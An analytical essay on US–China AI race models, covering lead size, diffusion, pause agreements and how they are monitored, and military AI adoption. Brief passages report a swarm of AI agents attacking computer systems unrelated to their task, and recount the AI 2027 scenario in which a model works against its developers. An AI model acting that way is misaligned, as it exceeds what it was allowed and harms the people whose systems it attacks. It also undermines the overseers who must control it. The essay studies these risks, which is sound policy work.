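In the model, halving the gap between the leader and its rival halves the leader's safety score. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) also treats this score as a measure of speed, because precautions slow development. On that reading, a closer rival makes AI both more dangerous and earlier. But halving enmity exactly cancels the effect of halving the gap. The paper proposes that companies pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, which works like lower enmity because the loser has less to lose.

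Enmity depends on what leaders think the winner will get. In September 2026 President Trump described the AI race as winner-takes-all, and Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, with a "winner's advantage" from 0 to 1, where 1 means winner-takes-all. A president who sincerely believes the value is near 1 will worry far more about a shrinking lead than someone who expects the runner-up to do well too. Public statements are imperfect evidence of such beliefs, since describing the race as all-or-nothing also helps win support for spending.

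### Knowing how close the rival is

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, information can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 3. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, there is no chance of disaster. The chance is 15 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 30 per cent if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

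That result assumes the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between states in which luck also matters, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how strongly performance affects the odds of winning. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is 6. At that value, a performance lead equal to a tenth of what a state would give up for complete safety nearly doubles its odds. Below the threshold, public information makes the race safer on average, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

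Both governments learn roughly where they stand from published tests such as CAISI's. On this model, a finding that China is eight months behind should ease the race, and a finding that it is six weeks behind could intensify it. Secrecy can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

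Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the fewer precautions both sides take, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. This is a serious problem for diffusion, which gives dangerous systems to two countries instead of one.

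However, a level race may sometimes be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but rises if enmity is moderate or the laggard has little hope of winning. The paper compares the laggard to a runner. A runner level with the leader can win honestly and one hopelessly behind gives up, but one slightly behind can win only by cutting corners. If China is slightly behind in this sense, helping it draw level would make it more careful. Armstrong and colleagues don't get this result, partly because the more capable side always wins in their model, so the laggard's recklessness never directly causes damage.

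People who fall behind seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a participant's risk of a setback, which could happen only if they won or tied. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of ending it.

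The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In the fullest version of an exploratory analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80 per cent. After both players had chosen safely, each step that a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the experimenters left out first-round choices. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

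### Races in which each side can respond

The models published in 2026 are about when racers would stop or slow down. In Gan's model, companies pass through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, but they would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. They race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The model takes its starting figures, 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so its comparisons are more informative than its absolute numbers.

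Gan's result on publication implies that, contrary to the usual view, complete and instant diffusion would delay the first dangerous capability. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real diffusion takes months, however, and any delay restores part of the reward for being first. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. Still, his result suggests that the effect of diffusion may change direction, so that shortening a lag from seven months to four could intensify a race even though eliminating the lag would end it.

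Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the more advanced firm goes, the greater the danger to both. While the danger is low, each firm does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. The race then becomes a coordination problem. It is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, as the AI race is often described, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did.

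In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stop by a definite point if each can see at once that the other has stopped. If they learn this too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces, and may increase, the proportional gain from advancing further. If it increases that gain, firms may go further before stopping than a monopolist would; otherwise they stop where a monopolist would. The claim that a closer rival makes the leader move faster is therefore more an assumption of the model than a result.

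*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, a leader may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up, and firms that are level may both hold back. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. Anthropic's early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview showed that this worry is realistic.

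Gan models firms that seek profit, as do Fudenberg and Koh, who suggest that their models may also apply to the United States and China. Emery-Xu et al. and Stafford et al. model states. The difference matters most for trust and monitoring, because American companies share a government that could inspect them and impose a common rule, while the United States and China would have to rely on a treaty or on spying.

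### DeepSeek R1 and a stolen model

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was a real-world test of how Americans react when a rival suddenly looks closer. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors apparently feared that cheap imitation would make heavy spending on chips pointless. By that reasoning, a closer rival would slow the leader by discouraging it from investing.

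The companies kept spending after R1 came out. Microsoft had already said it would spend $80 billion on data centres in its financial year. Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion four days after the release, and Alphabet announced about $75 billion in early February. Companies plan such budgets well in advance, so the announcements don't show that R1 made them spend more, but they do count against the idea that being copied quickly discourages companies from investing.

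The best evidence of hurry is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who welcomed the new competitor and said that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had promised the model for about that date before R1 appeared. In any case, bringing a release forward gives customers a model sooner without changing when the company has it, though it can leave less time for testing before release.

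President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. He had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety the day R1 was released, too early for the revocation to have been a response. In April his administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. A leader that feels a rival closing in can try to slow the rival down in this way instead of speeding up itself, but most racing models leave this option out.

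R1 may have changed the companies' pace so little because they were already racing one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have closer competitors at home than in China. In Gan's model, adding a third company to the first two shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 18, but adding a fourth shortens it only to 14.6. With four, every company is already putting all the computing power it can into research, so a fifth makes no difference.

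*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the same feature. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The American government tightens security and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project, while the company keeps automating its research as fast as it can, as before. The narrow lead matters most later that year, when researchers find signs that a newer model is working against its developers. The people in charge must decide whether to stop using it, and the main argument against stopping is that China is only about two months behind.

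## How much time a lead buys before the rival catches up

Many people want to keep China behind in AI for safety reasons. They reason that if the United States is far enough ahead, it can slow down and make its systems safe without China overtaking it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead for this reason and because a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

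Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the idea's most prominent supporter, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

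Amodei does not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These controls are meant to slow the spread of AI capabilities enough to leave time for caution.

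Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible, which everyone else can use to prepare (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution). She offers it as an alternative to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, and considers it more realistic and less authoritarian. Anthropic used such a buffer in its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

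The more of its lead the leader spends on safety, the less time defenders have to work with the system before the rival has one too. In the slow-diffusion timeline, the leader reaches a dangerous capability at month 24 and the rival at month 31. If the leader spends four extra months on safety and the rival's date does not move, the leader arrives at month 28 with a safer system, but defenders have only three months to work with it instead of seven.

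### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

A lead lets the leader slow down, but the leader may choose not to. President Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). A leader who thinks this way would try to protect a longer lead rather than use it to slow down. The longer lead would still delay the rival, and so give defenders more time, but it would not lead to extra safety work on the leader's own systems.

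The companies sound more willing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its competitors did. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

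Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Even a company that sincerely wants to use the American lead to slow down cannot do so alone, because it would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China. Amodei's plan therefore depends on companies in democratic countries agreeing on limits together. He says some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support, which makes the president's attitude matter more than the companies'.

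In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much, and for how long. The last question has at least a partial answer.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but China is only four to eight months behind. If China needed only that long to catch up once the leader stopped, the leader would not get even one extra year. Gan's November 2026 model of two rival countries shows why the leader might have longer.

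The follower's monthly progress is again a + δG, its own research plus copying. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ on the day the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for that date gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then. Both were moving at a + δG₀, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of copying to own research on the day the leader stops. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

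T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that copies nothing has a u of zero, and its catch-up time equals its lag. The more a follower copies, the longer its catch-up time is relative to its lag.

Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of about twelve months from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. For catching up to take twice as long as the lag, u must be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, and δ must be about 13 per cent a month. With a starting gap of 100 units, the follower catches up as follows.

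| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Own research, per month | Copying, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months but takes another six to close the rest, because there is less left to copy.

The 80 per cent is calculated from the two assumed figures, not measured, and it changes a great deal if they change. With a catch-up time of twelve months, copying would supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, but 58 per cent if it were eight. Published estimates of China's lag cover the whole range from four to eight months.

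ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow it. This suggests that China depends less on copying than Gan's example assumes. Without copying, a country whose own research ran at a fifth of the American speed would fall almost ten months further behind each year, so it would fall the extra seven months behind in about nine months.

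### What slower copying adds

If the United States halved δ on the day it stopped, the catch-up time in the constant-speed example would rise from 12 months to about 16, with the same starting gap. With no copying at all, it would rise to about 29.5 months.

Halving the follower's own research instead, for instance by denying it chips, also gives about 16 months. In Gan's formula, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds time in proportion to the lag, while the same cut in copying adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lag. Here the lag and that difference are both six months, so a 10 per cent cut in either research or copying adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time were less than twice the lag, cutting the follower's own research would add more time than the same cut in copying.

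These figures assume that copying slows only when the pause begins. If copying slowed well before the pause, the gap would have time to widen. If the leader moves at constant speed, halving δ eventually doubles the lag to 12 months and the catch-up time to 24 months. Only a little more than half of that widening would happen in the first year, which is a reason to tighten security early.

In Gan's full model, halving δ gives a catch-up time of only 14.9 months because research speeds up over time, unlike in the simple version. Computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year, and better AI makes research even more productive. A longer chase therefore gives the follower's own research more time to accelerate and make up for the lost copying. With no copying at all, the full model gives a catch-up time of about 20 months, compared with 29.5 in the simple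 version.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely. If the leader moves at a steady speed v and the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, and the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. In the constant-speed example, the leader could slow to a fifth of its original speed without being overtaken.

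The lag understates how much time the leader loses by slowing down. If the leader in the example halves its speed, the lag falls from six months to about four and a half, but the catch-up time falls from twelve months to less than seven. The leader therefore loses almost half of the time it would have in an emergency.

ChinaTalk also concludes that slowing down would shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. If copying American models moves Chinese labs forward by about six months, and American labs hold their models back six months longer, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may barely change. Holding models back gives companies more time for testing before release but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs, so it is less than Amodei is asking for.

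Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that slowing down would not give this up. He considers three risks: China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

His figure is also a check on Gan's. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a ninth of the leader's computing power would do its own research at a third of the leader's speed. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at sixteen to one, which would imply a quarter of the leader's speed. The follower in Gan's model does its own research at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to having 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. If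 Chinese research is as fast as these estimates of computing power imply, China copies less than Gan assumes, and a halted leader has less time. In another version of Gan's model, the follower does its own research at 27 per cent of the leader's speed and catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12.

### What the extra months do to the risk

Gan then estimates the chance of a catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI) during the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts them at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what they would have been.

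The last column of the table drops an assumption that the next part of this section discusses.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries must get through |
|---|---|---|
| Races, as does the follower | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses its chips to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
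| Moves slowly throughout, with more safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Slows only when monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower | 7% | 79% |

Halving the rate of diffusion lowers the 29 per cent to 18 per cent. Of those 11 points, 4.4 come from the rival catching up more slowly during a pause of the same length. The other 6.9 come from extending the pause to about 15 months, which the leader can now do without losing its lead. A leader therefore gets most of the benefit of slower diffusion only if it uses the extra months to stay paused.

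How the leader uses the pause matters more than either. Stopping research for a year and serving customers lowers the risk by nine points, and adding safety research lowers it by another 42. Three extra months of lead matter little compared with that choice, which is the best reason to take seriously the objection that a leader may not use its lead for safety.

If regulators let the leader run until its models become too risky and then slow it down, they reduce the danger from its own systems when there is no rival. When there is a rival, this rule makes matters worse than an open race, because the leader slows down just as the models become most dangerous, which is when letting the follower catch up does the most harm.

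All the percentages depend on judgements. Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff and 75 per cent, and he sets the productivity of safety research to match that group's guess about what regulation could achieve. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the leader's best pause starts more than a year into the takeoff rather than at the beginning, and it leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 29 per cent. The pause would also achieve less if safety research were less productive than Gan assumes.

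### If the first arrival does not end the danger

For the main results, Gan assumes that the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country completes the takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to intervene defensively. This assumption is very strong because the winner would need to be able to prevent a rival great power's AI from causing a catastrophe. That ability comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.

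Without that assumption, most pauses help little. The leader's 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 99 per cent in a race to 94 per cent. The pause makes the leader's own systems safer, but the follower still has to get through the same dangerous stage of development, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

Spreading safety knowledge then lowers the risk more than the pause alone does. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, the risk falls from 94 per cent to 62. If the follower keeps its own slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 per cent. In a full-speed race, the same changes lower the risk only from 99 per cent to 94, because neither country has had time to learn much worth sharing.

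The argument for restricting diffusion thus applies to capabilities and not to safety methods. Amodei expects published safety techniques to spread between companies. Capabilities and safety methods are separate variables in a model, but they are harder to separate in practice. A training method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a security rule that stops researchers from discussing their work with Chinese colleagues would block both kinds of knowledge.

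Gan's model also leaves out defences. Only the developers' safety knowledge reduces the danger, so in the model a country that used Toner's buffer to repair its software and protect its power grid would be no better off. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to adapt "resilience" and regard adaptation as a crucial complement to controls on capabilities. If the rival's AI stays dangerous after the leader has finished, resilience is more valuable than it is in the model.

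### Why near equals find an agreed pause harder to keep

For a pause of a given length, persuading the rival to join reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If the danger ends once the first country reaches dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent when both countries pause for 12 months and 29 per cent when only the leader does. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, whereas a leader pausing alone has to restart within a year.

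But either country might advance in secret. Gan uses "response window" for the time the other country has to find out and react. The leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's own research.

Whether a country gains by cheating on a pause depends on the stakes. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if they race, while a country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes racing and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent.

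A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that chance. If monitoring uncovers a cheat an average of m times a month, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later has more computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

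Month 18.9 is illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. Halving that cost moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9. The example also assumes milder risks than Gan's own simulation. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. Under those risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

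The window is shorter from the start when the rival is more like the leader. Each follower in the next table is six months behind, but some depend more on copying than others.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month at which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
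| None, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 months | Never |

A rival that copies is a better partner in an agreement to pause than an equally close rival that does its own research, because the copier slows down when the leader stops. Policies that push China to replace copying with its own research could therefore make a pause harder to keep, even if China's measured lag stays the same. The computing-power ratios of nine or sixteen to one suggest a follower like the one in the second row, or one even less dependent on copying. In this example, a pause with such a follower would hold for eight or nine months at most.

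If the two countries are level, one that secretly breaks an agreement to pause moves ahead at once, so the agreement can work only if a short lead gives little advantage. The pause is sustainable until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it is never sustainable if a six-month lead is enough.

At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of not being caught. A government that wanted a better chance of catching cheaters would have to pay for more inspections, and the agreement would become too expensive sooner.

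### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, says he wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

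The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, trains AI only in audited facilities, and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the one that could be sustained in Gan's example. Committing both countries to the same safety research would make the agreement more valuable to them, which in the example lengthens the pause from 18.9 months to 25.5. That is still less than half of five years, so Plan A needs either monitoring that is much cheaper relative to what is at stake or a limit on new chips, since the window in Gan's model shrinks only because computing power keeps growing.

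Plan A would be "radically transparent" and spread AI broadly, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Open research would bring the two countries closer to equality, which shortens the window, but it would also make a secret project easier to notice. Gan's figures suggest that the second effect can outweigh the first. At half the baseline monitoring cost, a pause becomes possible even with a rival that has the leader's computing power and is six months behind.

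China would also have to want the deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" and give that up in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Gan's model supports the first claim. If the follower expects 40 per cent of the control over the outcome of a race instead of half, the last sustainable month falls from 18.9 to 2.9, because the follower gains less from keeping the agreement and more from breaking it.

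### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments' agreements so far are much more modest. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

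Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI, but it is not clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, though neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

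Exchanging testing methods would spread safety knowledge, which slightly lowers the risk in Gan's model even if neither country slows down. The incident channel could help each side react faster to an accident, but it would not reveal a secret project because it relies on each side choosing to report its own accidents. IFP has urged the American government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Trump, however, told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

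## The argument that diffusion makes the two militaries evenly matched and so prevents war

One argument for letting AI spread to China is that it would help to keep the peace. If both countries have similar AI, the reasoning goes, their armed forces will be about equally strong, and neither will start a war that it could easily lose. The argument needs three premises:

1. Diffusion narrows the gap between the two countries' AI models.
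2. A narrower gap between models means a narrower gap between militaries.
3. Evenly matched states are less likely to fight.

The measurements only partly support the first premise. China has stayed four to eight months behind on average, and it does learn from American work. But nobody has measured how far behind it would be without that work, though ChinaTalk estimates about twice the present lag. More can be said against the other two premises, which are about armies and wars.

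### Why similar models need not mean similar militaries

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations differ in how much of each they require. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and few navies have run them well. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet in Horowitz's account many long-established armed groups never took it up because it didn't fit the way they worked. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object that he judges a group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide. Organisational capacity is also hard to measure, so it is easy to blame for any failure after the fact.

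A military can download an open-weight model for free, but running it is expensive. Thousands of AI agents working on logistics and intelligence at once would need a great many chips. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. If the United States has nine to sixteen times as much AI computing power as China, the two militaries could get very different amounts of work out of the same model. Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring how long a government would need to take over computing power in an emergency. A country with fewer chips could do better in a crisis if its military can start using them sooner.

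The organisational demands are probably larger. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure places to run, clear rules about who has authority, and connections to older systems that weren't designed to work with AI. Data is a particular problem. A model that recognises submarines by sound, for example, needs recordings that navies don't publish. Officers also need training in when to distrust the machine. China can't get any of this by copying a commercial model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

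Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached a similar conclusion about hardware in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that weapons have become too complex for a rival to build from stolen plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is held only by the engineers and firms that have done it. Imperial Germany matched Britain's newest type of battleship within a few years, but China, in their account, struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage.

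Model weights are an exception, because a copy performs as well as the original. The system around the weights, which links them to sensors, radios and missiles, is much harder to copy, as the F-22 is. So when a model spreads, the rival gets the part of a military AI system that is easiest to copy.

Simple weapons are also easier to copy than fighter jets. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are making the United States and its adversaries more evenly matched, and he calls the conflict with Iran America's first experience of this. The conflict is good evidence that a weaker state can now do more damage, but not that the two sides are at parity, since Iran can be more dangerous than before and still be far weaker than the United States.

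In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power by spreading slowly through many industries, often over decades. The country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use, whether or not it made the first breakthroughs. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. If he is right, China could match every American model and still fall behind in wealth, and eventually in the military power that wealth pays for.

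*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and CNAS thinks the attempt could sometimes fail.

This suggests that adoption takes years, whereas China's models lag by only months. The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of three to six months is effectively meaningless militarily. That goes too far for hacking, because an intelligence agency can use a capable model against a rival's networks soon after getting it, without new doctrine or many new staff. The second premise is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for a war at sea.

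### What the two militaries are buying and using

The most detailed public evidence about China comes from requests to suppliers by its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese text of the requests they analysed.

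The requests cover land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and psychological warfare. The PLA asked for software that picks out camouflaged soldiers, tools that forecast political unrest from the news, and a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also asked many times for ways to find submarines, an area where the United States has a large advantage. Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. The PLA specified DeepSeek's models in some requests and sought American chips in others.

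Probasco and colleagues see a pattern of the PLA countering American strengths. If they are right, the PLA could become a much more dangerous opponent in a war over Taiwan without coming to resemble the American military.

A request doesn't show that the PLA received anything useful, and Probasco and colleagues don't claim to measure adoption. They used only public documents and didn't count requests by purpose, so they can't show how much more the PLA cares about submarines than about translation. Their work is also hard for outsiders to check, because the documents are no longer online and the report doesn't cite them individually.

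Contracts are a step closer to adoption. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET counted 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned companies still lead, but suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, and two thirds of those suppliers were founded after 2010, so Chinese commercial AI seems to have a route into the armed forces.

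*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. The second premise depends on cases like this, in which one side's commercial model directly improves the other side's military systems. But training a system in a laboratory is a long way from putting it into service.

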